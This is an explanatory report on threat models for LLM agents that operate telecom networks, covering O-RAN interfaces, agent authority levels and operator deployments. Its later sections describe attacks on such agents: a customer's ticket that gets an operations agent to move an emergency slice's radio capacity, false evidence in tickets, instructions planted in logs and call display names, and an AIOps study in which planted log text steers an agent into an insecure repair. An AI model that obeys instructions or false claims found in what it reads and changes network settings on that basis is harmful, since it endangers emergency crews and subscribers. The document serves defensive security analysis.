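# Security threat models for LLM-driven network automation in telecommunications

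## How a written request becomes a change in a telecom network

Telecommunications operators have automated their networks for decades, first with scripts and later with programmable controllers. The newest layer is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and responds to a prompt with text, including commands and configuration. Once an operator connects an LLM to the systems that control its network, text that the LLM reads can lead to a control action, meaning any command that changes how the network behaves, such as one that sets a firewall rule or a share of radio capacity. That text can be a request typed by an engineer or a line in a log file that no engineer has read.

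Engineers who want to secure such a system usually begin with a threat model, a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, what those attackers can reach, what damage they could do and which defenses could stop them. Much of the work is finding trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties or components that do not deserve equal trust. For example, there is a trust boundary between a customer's phone and the base station it connects to. Finding the less obvious boundaries takes some knowledge of how a mobile network fits together.

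### The parts of a mobile network

A phone first connects to the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and controllers that link devices to the operator's core network. The transport network, mostly fiber and routers, carries traffic between those sites and the core. The core authenticates subscribers, sets up data sessions, tracks devices as they move and passes traffic to the internet. Many operators also keep servers at the edge, close to the base stations, for applications that need faster responses than a distant data center can provide. An operator can also create slices that span all these parts of the network. Slices are logical networks that share physical equipment but have their own service guarantees.

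Each of these domains now takes instructions from other software, so an LLM can send it instructions too. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry points. In the transport network, a central controller keeps a map of the whole topology and computes routes, and an AI agent can request a new route through a programming interface. Core functions exchange messages over HTTP/2, an ordinary web protocol; one function supplies analytics, such as warnings of abnormal traffic, and another gives outside programs controlled access to the core. At the edge, a program specifies the desired state, and an orchestrator such as Kubernetes rearranges the workloads to match it.

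O-RAN is a radio access network (RAN) design with open interfaces between components that different vendors can supply. Its control platform is the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The near-real-time part of the RIC runs control applications called xApps in loops that take less than a second, while the slower part runs rApps, which handle policy. Together, these applications can control how much radio capacity users get, where antennas aim their beams and when a moving phone switches to another base station. Third parties can write them, so an operator's RIC may run code from several companies.

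The operator's management systems sit above the domains. These are the inventory, alarm consoles, ticket queues and orchestration tools that staff use to run the whole network. They receive telemetry (logs, measurements, traces and alerts about the network's state) from the domains and send configuration down to them.

### One request, five stages

An intent describes the result someone wants from the network, but not how to configure the network to achieve it. An example from Ameur and colleagues is a request for an end-to-end service made up of a base station, a slice of the core and an edge application, with guaranteed throughput of 1 gigabit per second and very low latency. In intent-based networking, that request passes through five stages.

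*Profiling* captures the engineer's intent. Current standards encode intents in structured formats such as JSON or YAML, so the engineer has to know the data model. An LLM lets the engineer write the intent in plain language instead, and it can prompt for any missing details.

*Translation*, the most obvious job for a language model, breaks the request down into separate configurations for radio, transport, core and edge. *Advanced LLM-Enhanced Intent-Based 5G Network Management using Dynamic Semantic Routes* (Townsend and Manias, 2026) presents a small implementation. The program first classifies the operator's message. An encoder, a model that turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings, scores the message against forty sample phrases for each type of request, and the program selects a type if the score is above that type's threshold. A message that resembles none of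 the samples triggers nothing. Mistral 7B, a small open model, then fills in a fixed form. It must enter a request for a notice every 65 minutes as one hour and five minutes, and a question about the last four intents as the numbers −1 to −4.

The model in this design can choose from only two menu entries, a recurring status notice and a report on earlier intents, and neither changes the network. Townsend and Manias also assume a knowledgeable operator who always supplies the necessary details, and they don't cover execution after the form is completed. A model that writes slice or router configuration from free text has far more freedom, and its mistakes can affect more of the network.

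*Resolution* checks whether the new request conflicts with others that need the same resources. For example, two slices may each have a valid claim to radio capacity, but a single cell may not have enough for both. An LLM can explain the conflict or draft a compromise, though conventional software is better suited to the arithmetic. The check can miss a harmful combination of requests even when everyone involved is honest.

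During *activation*, the controllers receive their configurations and apply them. If an LLM takes part in this stage, it issues commands and no longer produces a document for someone to read.

*Assurance* then monitors whether the service performs as promised. The European standards body ETSI has a framework for a version of this without human intervention, called zero-touch network and service management. Ameur and colleagues describe a loop that detects or predicts a fault, typically with a time-series model, then looks for the root cause and selects a remedy. Selecting a remedy takes planning, which explains much of the current interest in using LLMs for this work. Telemetry starts the loop, and a fault report can lead to a new configuration without anyone typing a request.

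### What turns a model into an agent

On its own, an LLM only produces text. An agent is software in which an LLM chooses and calls tools over one or more steps to complete a task. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a function, such as one that reads logs or applies a configuration. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next prompt. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that, beyond answering prompts, such a system retrieves operational context, invokes tools, keeps state between steps, validates intermediate outputs and recovers from failed actions.

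When a base station raises an alarm, the agent might fetch the alarm, search old tickets for similar cases, query the counters of neighboring cells, find that someone changed a setting an hour earlier, and draft a command to reverse the change. Retrieval supplies the tickets, tools supply the counters and the change log, and memory, which may be only a running transcript, keeps the earlier findings available when the agent drafts the command. *Automation of Network Fault Analysis and Prospects for Autonomous Operations*, by Fukushima, Funayama and colleagues at the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO, proposes a similar agent that combines retrieval with an LLM to automate root-cause analysis and guidance on corrective action in commercial operations.

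All of this material reaches the model as text, in the same stream as its instructions. An artifact is a piece of operational text that the model reads as evidence, such as a ticket, log excerpt, procedure or chat message. An LLM cannot reliably distinguish the evidence in an artifact from an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads for its task, such as a trouble ticket comment containing an instruction to open a firewall port. An attacker who can get text into something the agent will read does not need an account on the management system.

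### Read, propose, apply

How much an injected instruction can achieve depends on the agent's authority, the set of actions it has permission to take. Three levels cover most of the systems that operators describe:

- **Read.** The agent can query telemetry and records and explain what it finds. A person decides what to do and does it.
- **Propose.** The agent prepares a specific change, such as a configuration file or a radio policy, which takes effect only after a person approves it.
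- **Apply.** The agent's own tool calls change the network, within whatever limits the operator has set.

Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between output that remains advisory, output that requires human approval and output that runs automatically within an authorized scope. They want to separate proposing a change from executing it, so that controllers, verification programs and change-management procedures outside the model have final control over what is executed. The industry association TM Forum has a finer scale of autonomy, but the three levels are enough to show where a manipulated model can do direct harm. The levels also fit individual tools better than whole products, because the same agent might apply a small power adjustment by itself but only propose a routing change.

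In the near-real-time RIC, an xApp's control loop closes in under a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each change. An operator who wants human judgment in this loop has to review the xApp and the limits on what it may do beforehand, or settle for reading the logs afterwards. Policies from rApps operate on a slower timescale and can wait for human approval, but a bad policy may still affect many fast decisions before anyone notices the effect.

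LLMs themselves currently seem too slow for the fast loop. Volt Active Data's *Agentic AI in Telecoms*, a vendor's summary of research by the consultancy STL Partners, attributes this to the time a model takes to answer and the danger of acting on stale network data. It also reports that no live network deployments depend on sub-second data. Volt sells software for real-time data, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, LLMs are more likely for now to write or adjust policies that faster, conventional programs carry out. That would leave operators time for review, if they choose to use it.

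### Which operators run agents in live networks

Estimates of how many operators have deployed AI agents depend heavily on who is counting and what they count. Google Cloud, which sells AI models to operators, found more than half of telecoms running agents in production, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026), written for the consultancy Analysys Mason, draws on more than 46 operator projects and concludes that most operators are still piloting. The trade publication TelecomTV assessed 56 operators on evidence published up to 30 June 2026, and counted a deployment only where the operator had published something that showed it running (*New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners*, 2026). Its index found very few genuinely agentic systems in production (Pearce, *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*,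 2026).

These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because an "agent in production" can be a customer-service assistant. *Agentic AI in telecoms*, Cameron's analysis of 64 announcements and demonstrations from the 2026 Mobile World Congress, describes agents entering areas such as billing and field maintenance, which need no real-time network data, while trials focus more on the network.

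The broadest count of how much authority operators give AI agents is *AI Agents in Telecom*, by TeckNexus, a small research and marketing firm. It covers 50 operators and agents of every kind, including those for customer service. At 54% of the operators, a person executes every action that an agent recommends. At another 42%, agents complete routine work alone and people step in for exceptions. TeckNexus found no operator that had removed people from the process entirely. The firm sells the underlying data and publishes only a summary, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

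The Japanese operator KDDI has an agent at the read level. It correlates equipment alarms, affected services and recent maintenance work to identify the cause of a failure, and staff take over from there. *Starting Operation of "Fault Recovery support Agent"* also sets out KDDI's plan for fiscal year 2026, an "Autonomous Maintenance Agent" that would move from the read level to the apply level by carrying out recovery measures such as isolating equipment.

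In the United States, AT&T (2025) describes agents in general as software that plans and executes a task from beginning to end, with human guidance and intervention when needed. According to the trade site Converge Digest, AT&T's engineers can build agents that correlate telemetry, check recent change logs and identify known issues. These network tasks are narrower and only require read access. The first production deployment of the tool used to build these agents processes customer service updates, with mandatory human checkpoints.

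NTT DOCOMO has gone somewhat further. Its agentic maintenance system went live across its mobile network on 4 February 2026 (NTT DOCOMO, *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance*, 2026). The company's conference slides, *AI Centric Network*, describe several agents that analyze data from over a million network devices, detect anomalies and recommend actions. This puts the system at the propose level, or just short of it if the recommendations are only advice. DOCOMO also uses agentic tools from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to automate the design and deployment of its 5G core. AWS (2026) says this cut deployment time by about 80%.

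Some prominent operators are less advanced than their publicity suggests. SoftBank only began verifying its multi-agent platform for autonomous base-station integration in March, according to TeckNexus (2026), and at the end of June TelecomTV judged that many of SK Telecom's efforts were still at the planning stage. In November, Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, still described the industry's agents as tools that analyze data, identify faults and recommend actions, and described acting without human intervention as the longer-term ambition.

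Deutsche Telekom is the clearest exception. Its RAN Guardian Agent, built with Google's Gemini models, has run in the German network since November 2025 and works at the apply level. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports for the company that the agent autonomously triggered more than 100 remediation actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites around some 130 events in advance. Five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them. The company says managing a major event now takes around a minute, down from hours. These are the operator's own figures, and they describe a narrow task. Deutsche Telekom has also designed and tested a broader successor, MINDR, to diagnose and repair faults across radio, transport and core. When the company announced MINDR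 in early 2026, the first production releases were due later that year.

RAN Guardian uses three agents in sequence, as Geelen described in the launch announcement. The first scans online directories and social media for upcoming public events, estimates their size and location, and automatically verifies this information. The second compares the expected crowd with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors the load in real time and recommends measures. The third carries them out by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. Text that any member of the public can write can therefore affect the settings of a commercial radio network, and there is a trust boundary at the first step, where the agent reads that text.

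## Mapping the inputs, and what authentication and encryption leave open

A threat model starts with a data flow diagram, in which an engineer draws every program, data store and outside party, connects them with arrows for the data that passes between them, and marks each arrow that crosses a trust boundary. For a conventional program, labeling each arrow with the sending machine and protocol is usually enough. An LLM acts on the meaning of text, so the arrows into it also need labels showing who wrote the content. For example, a customer may have written most of a ticket that the ticketing system sends to the LLM.

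### An operations agent

In this example, a fictional mobile operator uses an agent in its operations center. The operator runs several slices over the same base stations, including a priority slice for ambulance and fire crews, one for ordinary subscribers and one leased to a logistics company. Engineers type requests to the agent, such as asking why service is slow around the port. The agent then reads trouble tickets, alerts and slice telemetry (the load, throughput and delay of each slice). Two of its tools change the network. One sets a slice's share of radio capacity in a group of cells, and the other edits the access rules, which determine which devices and addresses can reach parts of the network. For now, the example assumes that the agent works at the apply level with both tools.

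The agent runs in the service management and orchestration (SMO) layer, the software that manages an O-RAN network and contains the slower part of the RIC. When the agent changes a slice's share, the slower part of the RIC sends the new value as a policy to the near-real-time part over the A1 interface. An xApp there turns the policy into commands, which go to the base stations over the E2 interface. The O1 interface carries configuration from the SMO to the network components and their alarms back to the SMO.

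A real agent would probably read more than this. Agentic O-RAN systems need intents, logs, policies, standards, tool descriptions, historical decisions and feedback as well as numerical data, according to *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data that O-RAN applications use. The table below therefore includes some inputs the agent might acquire later.

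| Input | Sender | Who wrote the content | What authentication proves | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Engineer's console | The engineer, who may paste in text from an email or ticket | Which engineer logged in | The agent's task and its limits |
| Trouble ticket | Ticketing system | A customer, call-center staff or another program | That the ticketing system sent it, and perhaps which customer logged in | The suspected cause and the remedy |
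| Alert | Network component, over O1 | The vendor's software, sometimes with names or values from elsewhere | Which component raised it | What the agent investigates, and how urgently |
| Slice telemetry | Base stations and the RIC | Measuring equipment, partly from reports that phones send | Which component reported the numbers | Slice shares |
| Log excerpt | Network component or edge server | The component's software, plus strings that a phone or web client supplied | Which machine kept the log | The suspected cause and the access rules |
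| Procedure or past decision | Internal document store | Staff, vendors or earlier runs of the agent | That the store sent it, and perhaps who uploaded it | The choice of remedy |
| Tool description | Tool server | The tool's developer | Which server offers the tool | Which tool the agent calls, and with what values |
| Public event listings | Outside website | Anyone who can publish there | At most, which website supplied them | Advance changes to capacity |

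The last row, which matches Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, is the easiest to recognize as untrusted. The log row is harder to recognize because a trustworthy machine can still log text from an untrusted source.

Subscribers and outsiders can fill in more fields than engineers might expect. A phone sends the name of the data network it is requesting when it opens a session. Devices send host names, internet calls can carry a display name that the caller chose, and a browser connecting to an edge application sends its user-agent string and the address it is requesting. A business customer may be able to name its own sites or devices in the operator's portal. Whether any of these strings reaches the agent depends on what the equipment logs and how much of each log the operator's software copies into the prompt, so an engineer has to trace each field through the actual system.

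Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, analyze the same problem in cloud computing. They built an agent that investigates intruders who touch a decoy storage bucket on Amazon's cloud. The provider's logs record file names and browser descriptions exactly as the client sent them, so an intruder can choose a file name that reads as an instruction to whatever program analyzes the log. The log entry is still accurate, because the intruder did send that string. They propose dividing each record into fields that the provider generated, such as the source address, and fields that the client supplied. The software would limit the length of the client's fields, escape special characters and mark the text as data before the model sees it. Their prototype uses only provider-generated fields to group events into sessions, but it does not implement the other protections. They did not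 test an attack of this kind, so the paper does not show how often one would succeed. The argument applies to telecom logs as well because it depends only on how logging works.

Alerts leave less room for this when they follow a fixed format, because an attacker can do little with a field that accepts only a code from a list. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) lists a first specification for O1 alarms, with common definitions for alarm records and notifications. Any free-text description in such a record would still need its own row in the table.

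### Who might write to these inputs

The standard O-RAN threat analysis, ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), groups attackers into cyber-criminals, insiders, hacktivists, cyber-terrorists, nation-states and "script kiddies", who lack deep technical expertise or resources. These categories describe motive and skill, which help an operator estimate how persistent an attacker will be, but not which inputs the attacker can reach.

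It also makes sense to sort the operations agent's attackers by access. A subscriber can write to the ticket form and to any fields a phone fills in. The logistics company can too, and it has a commercial reason to want more capacity for its slice. A software supplier may write an xApp or a tool description, and a partner company that runs some of the cells can misreport its telemetry. An employee can edit the procedures that the agent consults. Nation-states can also submit tickets, and they have the resources to attack the interfaces directly.

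Sorting attackers by access shifts the position of the least skilled ones most. Without an agent, someone who wanted to change a slice's share generally needed a way into the management network or an employee's help. If the agent follows instructions written in tickets, that person may need only a customer account.

### The threats that existing standards address

Most of the risks to the operations agent's connections don't involve language models. Each open interface between O-RAN's components is another place to attack. Liang and Zhang's review of O-RAN's threats and defenses, *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026), notes that the same modular design also makes a faulty part easier to isolate and replace.

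The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the O-RAN specifications, maintains a threat analysis and a matching set of requirements. ETSI republished both in June 2025, the requirements as *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025). The Alliance issued newer versions in February 2026, and its security overview (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026) lists the current protections for each interface.

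| Interface | What it carries | What an attacker might do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Policies from the slower part of the RIC to the near-real-time part | Read, change or inject a policy | TLS encryption, mutual TLS, OAuth 2.0 permissions |
| E2 | Measurements from base stations, and commands to them | Read, change or inject measurements or commands | IPsec encryption and authentication; the RIC decides which xApps may send commands |
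| O1 | Configuration and alarms between the SMO and network components | Change settings, or hide a failure | TLS encryption, mutual TLS, access groups |

*Impersonation and tampering.* In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate, a signed document that ties its identity to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on temporary keys, which they use to encrypt the traffic and attach a check value to each message. An eavesdropper sees only encrypted data. If someone alters a message in transit, the check value no longer matches, and a recorded message fails if an attacker resends it. IPsec protects network packets in a similar way. ETSI's requirements specify IPsec for E2 because they class the E2 functions as time-critical and unsuited to TLS.

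3GPP, the body that standardizes 5G, covers connections that O-RAN inherits from ordinary 5G. Its *TS 33.523* (2025) includes tests of whether a split base station keeps user data confidential and unaltered on F1, the link between its two main parts. The specification also includes fuzz testing, in which testers send malformed input to see whether the equipment fails.

*Permissions.* Both A1 and O1 also limit what an authenticated component may do. On A1, the sender must present an OAuth token, issued by an authorization server, that lists what the holder may do. On O1, the defaults allow reading but refuse writes and commands unless a rule permits them. ETSI's requirements define five user groups for O1. One can only monitor the network, while the network-management group can read, write and execute operations on all configuration data except the access-control settings. An operator that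 put the agent's account in that group would give it far more authority than it needs to edit a few access rules.

*Stolen credentials.* An attacker with a valid password or private key passes the identity check. ETSI warns in its threat analysis that compromised accounts let attackers bypass access controls, raise their privileges and avoid detection. Narrow permissions reduce what a stolen account can do. The O-RAN ALLIANCE overview also includes expiry times on authorization decisions and counters that help detect attacks on the login process. For the operations agent, the important credential is the one its own tools use, because anyone who steals it can change slice shares without involving the model.

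*Malicious xApps.* A harmful xApp could track a subscriber's location, lower a user's priority or issue commands that conflict with the base station's own decisions until service fails. Under the current requirements, the vendor signs each application, the SMO checks the signature, and every xApp gets a unique identity with only the permissions it needs. A valid signature confirms who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it since signing, but a trusted supplier could still have included a deliberate backdoor, a case ETSI's analysis allows for.

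Authentication and encryption do little against flooding, in which an attacker sends too much traffic. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, which tests A1, E2 and F1 on an open-source deployment, cites a 2024 figure that 60% of the risks found in O-RAN concern denial of service or degraded performance. The requirements call for the RIC to recover from a flood on A1 without catastrophic failure, which is a more modest aim than preventing the flood.

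*Log tampering.* An intruder in the SMO could change or delete log entries to avoid detection or cause confusion. The requirements include encryption and integrity protection for logs, both stored and in transit. These protections matter more when an agent reads the logs, because a false entry can then lead to a wrong repair. But they protect entries from later changes, so they also preserve any hostile string that a client originally supplied.

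The standards do not assume that everything from an authenticated component is safe. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), the later edition of its threat analysis, adopts zero trust, a set of principles under which no device is trusted because of its location and an adversary may always be inside the network. ETSI also requires the near-real-time RIC to detect and resist "content-related attacks" on A1 and E2, and names injection and buffer overflows as the most common examples. Both use malformed or specially built data to make a program misbehave. Engineers can usually defend against them by checking each message against its expected format, but a false statement in a well-formed ticket would pass that check.

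### How the priority slice loses capacity

The difference is easiest to see with one harmful outcome and two ways to cause it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the priority slice has 30% of the radio capacity around the port, and an attacker wants to cut it to 10% and give the other 20% to the logistics slice.

In the first attack, the attacker has broken into a machine on the management network and writes a false A1 policy with the new shares. Without protection on A1, the near-real-time RIC would accept the policy and the xApps would carry it out. According to ETSI's analysis, a false policy stays in force until the RIC changes it, deletes it or restarts, so one message could cause lasting harm.

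Mutual TLS blocks this attack at the connection, because the attacker's machine lacks the private key it needs to prove that it is the slower part of the RIC. If the attacker instead intercepts a genuine policy and changes the 30 to a 10, the check value no longer matches and the receiver discards the message. The receiver also refuses a machine that has a valid certificate but no suitable OAuth token. To succeed, the attacker would need to steal the key and obtain a token, or take over the RIC itself.

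In the second attack, someone at the logistics company logs in to the customer portal and opens a ticket about slow uploads. They end the ticket with a note claiming that the priority slice is left over from a test, that no emergency crews use it, and that automated tools should move its capacity to the logistics slice. When an engineer then asks the agent why service is slow at the port, the agent retrieves the ticket. The model accepts the note and calls the tool that changes slice shares. The next section covers experiments on how readily models do this.

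Every security check now passes. The portal has correctly identified the customer, and TLS has delivered the ticket to the agent unaltered. The agent calls a tool that its account is allowed to use. The non-real-time RIC then sends a well-formed policy over A1 with its real certificate and a valid token, so the policy passes the near-real-time RIC's checks. Nobody has forged, intercepted or stolen anything. None of these checks covers whether a logistics company should be able to decide how much capacity the fire service gets.

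The customer's identity also gets lost. The ticketing system records who wrote the note, but the A1 policy shows only that the RIC sent it, and the change log probably names the agent's account. Manivannan and Alharthi describe a related problem in cloud logs, which attribute actions to a temporary credential, but an investigator needs the lasting identity behind it. An operator that wants to reconstruct the second attack would have to store each tool call and what the model had read before it.

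If tighter permissions excluded the priority slice from the agent's token, the change would fail whatever the ticket contained. But an agent that manages congestion may have a legitimate reason to adjust that slice, and permission to set the slice's share usually allows good and bad values alike. A policy gate, a deterministic check outside the model, could enforce a minimum share.

### False numbers in a machine-learning xApp

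Misleading content in authentic messages is a problem for older machine-learning systems too. Many xApps use models that forecast or classify from measurements rather than language. An attacker who controls a source of measurements can shift the numbers until the model makes a mistake that benefits the attacker.

In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic steering, the function that decides which cell serves each phone. In the design they used, one xApp collects measurements from the cells, and another checks every 10 milliseconds for phones with unusually poor service. A prediction model forecasts the quality of service in the neighboring cells for each of those phones. The steering xApp then uses the forecasts and a policy from A1 to decide whether to move the phone.

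Their attacker is a company that runs one cell in a network shared by several operators. Such a company may earn money for each device it serves, which would give it a reason to attract more. It trains its own copy of the prediction model and uses it to search for false measurements that would make its cell look better than it is. The cell then reports them over its ordinary connection. In a testbed that joined a network simulator to the open-source RIC software, the cell received 248.5% more devices on average than when it reported honestly. Mutual authentication would not have prevented this, because the cell really was the sender.

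This attack and the hostile ticket therefore get past authentication for the same reason, but they differ in what the attacker needs and what damage is possible. The cell's owner had to control a base station, build a substitute model and work out numbers that fooled a particular forecast. Even then, the attack could only distort a quality score, because that is all the prediction model outputs. Writing a hostile ticket takes no mathematics. If the model follows the ticket's text, the attacker can misuse any tool the agent can call, so the same ticket form could be used to change a slice share or open an access rule.

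Defenders also have more ways to check numbers than text. Aizikovich and colleagues trained neural networks on honest reports from each cell and from the network around it, then flagged reports that did not fit the learned pattern. On simulated attacks, the detector reached 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect.) An attacker who knew about the detector might choose less conspicuous numbers, but neighboring cells measure related quantities, so a false report tends to be inconsistent with other reports. A ticket's claim that a slice is unused can't be checked against a statistical pattern in this way. The agent could compare the claim with the slice's telemetry, but that would expose a false claim only if the designer had built in the check and the slice was carrying traffic at the time.

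In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes text, but only to disrupt a detector. The paper assumes a malicious xApp that can write to the RIC's shared database, where other xApps read the signaling messages that phones exchange with the network. The xApp replaces some letters in the message names with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic С for a Latin C. The altered names look the same to a person but don't match in software that expects exact names.

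They tried this on a set of 1,016 messages, 20 of them attacks and five with altered letters. Ten versions of a conventional neural-network detector all crashed at the first altered message. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM, processed every message without crashing, but it detected attacks poorly, with F1 scores between 0.087 and 0.319. The conventional detector had scored above 0.75 in most settings on untampered data, though on a somewhat different test set. Because only five messages were altered, the experiment shows that the crash can happen but provides little evidence about detection rates. Better error handling would also have prevented the crash, though the detector might then have skipped the altered messages.

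The LLM took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per message on a data-center GPU, fast enough for the near-real-time RIC. The earlier point that LLMs are too slow for that loop applies more to agents that plan and call tools than to a small model that only labels messages as normal or anomalous.

The attack in the experiment also depends on how well the operator protects the database. Dayaratne and colleagues justify the xApp's write access by citing earlier findings that O-RAN databases lacked robust authentication and authorization. ETSI now requires the RIC to authenticate xApps before they use its databases and to authorize their access. An operator that enforces these requirements with narrow permissions can block the attack. But database permissions will not remove hostile strings that a phone put in the messages.

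### Is the threat new?

A security engineer could object that none of this needs a new category, because attackers have planted text in logs for decades. In ordinary log injection, someone types a line break and a fake entry into a field such as a user name, and anyone who later reads the log sees an event that never happened. The Log4Shell flaw of 2021 was more serious because attackers could put a short string into a field that a server would log, and a widely used logging library would fetch and run their code. An outsider's text reached a trusted program through legitimate logging, as it does in Manivannan and Alharthi's cloud agent.

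The engineer could also describe the agent as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records, because nothing in the system connected the file name to the user who had supplied it. In the second attack on the priority slice, the agent corresponds to the compiler and the logistics company to the user.

 

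The known fixes only partly carry over to LLMs, though. Programmers stop ordinary log injection by escaping line breaks, and the similar attack on databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Log4j's developers could fix Log4Shell by removing the feature that ran the code. An LLM has no separate channel for data. Some of the measures Manivannan and Alharthi propose, such as a length limit, work regardless of the model, but labeling a region of the prompt as data works only if the model follows the label.

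The usual fix for the confused deputy problem is to make the program act with the authority of whoever made the request. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file as the user, and failed. This works for the operations agent when a customer makes a request directly. It is harder when the agent has read ten tickets, a log and a procedure from different people before it calls a tool, because the call does not show which of these texts caused it.

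False evidence is even harder to defend against than a planted instruction. Suppose the logistics company leaves out the instruction and writes only that no emergency crews use the priority slice. The engineer has asked the agent to relieve congestion and has the authority to change slice shares, so if the agent acts with that authority, the harmful change is still permitted. The closest precedent is ordinary deception, since a false ticket can also mislead a human engineer. But a human might phone the fire service before cutting its capacity, while an agent will do so only if someone has built that step into its work.

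The threat is also new in a practical sense, because designers have often overlooked it. Manivannan and Alharthi compare their work with six earlier systems for detecting or investigating attacks, most of which use language models, and report that none treated telemetry as untrusted. The O-RAN documents begin to address the problem. ETSI's analysis lists poisoned training data, altered models and pretrained models with hidden malicious behavior, and separately warns that attackers could corrupt outside data that the SMO uses. That last threat is closest to the hostile ticket, but the analysis attributes it to weak security at the outside source, which the ticket doesn't require. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's current AI requirements include secure sourcing and sanitization of data, and the group has a work item on secure AI.

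The older ideas remain the best guide for placing the operations agent's defenses around what it is authorized to do, where a check can hold even when the model is wrong. But engineers cannot expect careful cleaning of the input to fix the flaw, as they could in the older cases.

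## Malicious instructions and false evidence in what the model reads

An LLM reads its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The operations agent's prompt begins with the developer's standing instructions, such as a rule against changing the priority slice without approval. The engineer's request comes next, followed by the results of each tool call, including the text of any tickets and logs. The model computes each new token of its answer from the whole sequence, and it processes the developer's rule in the same way as the customer's complaint.

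Chat models use markers to show where the standing instructions end and where a user's message or a tool result begins. Developers also train models to give priority to text in the more trusted parts, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. But the markers are ordinary tokens, and the model learns this priority from examples. A model that has learned to ignore commands in tool results will usually do so, but it may fail when the text is unlike its training examples.

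Learning to ignore malicious instructions is harder for an agent whose work requires it to act on what it reads. If an engineer asks it to fix slow uploads and the vendor's procedure calls for restarting a component, the agent should probably restart it. If the same instruction appears in an anonymous comment on a ticket, the agent should be more careful. The model therefore has to judge who wrote the instruction and whether that person should influence the repair, but the prompt often doesn't contain enough information to tell. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues conclude in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that prompt injection still has no reliable solution that works in every context and remains an open problem against attackers who adapt.

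### Direct injection, indirect injection and false evidence

In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions from the system or the developer. For example, an engineer with limited rights might tell the operations agent that the rule about the priority slice no longer applies. The operator knows which account sent the request and can restrict that account, so this is close to ordinary misuse by an insider. The risk grows if the operator also lets customers chat with the agent, because any subscriber can then attempt an injection.

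In indirect injection, the malicious instruction is in something the agent reads, so the user who made the request is innocent and may be the victim. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward the user's messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes one of them. Similarly, a caller could put the same malicious instruction in the display name of thousands of calls to a telecom network, where the operator's agent would encounter it if it read the call logs.

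Models have generally resisted direct prompt injection better than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct attacks but higher rates against attacks through tools and outside content. This is a concern for network operations, where most of what an agent reads is outside content.

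False evidence contains no commands. A filter that looks for commands should catch a ticket in which the logistics company tells automated tools to move the priority slice's capacity, and it might catch one that says the operator fixed the same problem that way last month. But it would miss a ticket in which the company says only that emergency crews have stopped using the slice. The agent can't disregard all such statements either, because most of what customers and staff write in tickets is true and the agent needs it to diagnose faults.

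### An outsider's text in the error logs

The most detailed experiments on this problem come from AIOps (AI for IT operations), in which agents diagnose and repair computer services. Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who has no privileged access and doesn't know which model or agent the target uses, which inputs reach its telemetry, or whether a person approves its repairs. The attacker can only use the public website or programming interface, as a customer could. The target must run an agent, and at least one of its telemetry records must include something that a visitor sent. The study also assumes that the defender hasn't anticipated the attack, although a separate test added commercial and academic filters.

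The attack relies on the detailed error records that programs keep so engineers can find out what went wrong. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, a web server typically logs the address they asked for, and often the browser's description of itself. A failed login may leave the user name in the log. An attacker can therefore put text of their choice in these fields and cause errors on purpose so that it is logged.

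Pasquini and colleagues automated the process. One program finds the places where an application accepts input, and a second sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in one field after another. In an example run on a social network application, 120 requests left 29 telemetry records containing the text. The errors can also activate the agent. In the main tests, more than 100 failed requests within a minute raised an alert that started an investigation. In the run that the paper describes step by step, the agent first checked several measurements, then reached the planted text at its fifth step, when it fetched the web server's logs.

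The planted text offers a plausible cause for the errors, then a repair that fits this cause but leaves the system open to attack. Pasquini and colleagues call the technique adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is when an AI system reaches its goal by an unintended shortcut. Here the agent's goal is to find a cause and a fix, and the text supplies both. The planted text is mostly false evidence, though the repair may be worded as an instruction, as it would be in a manual.

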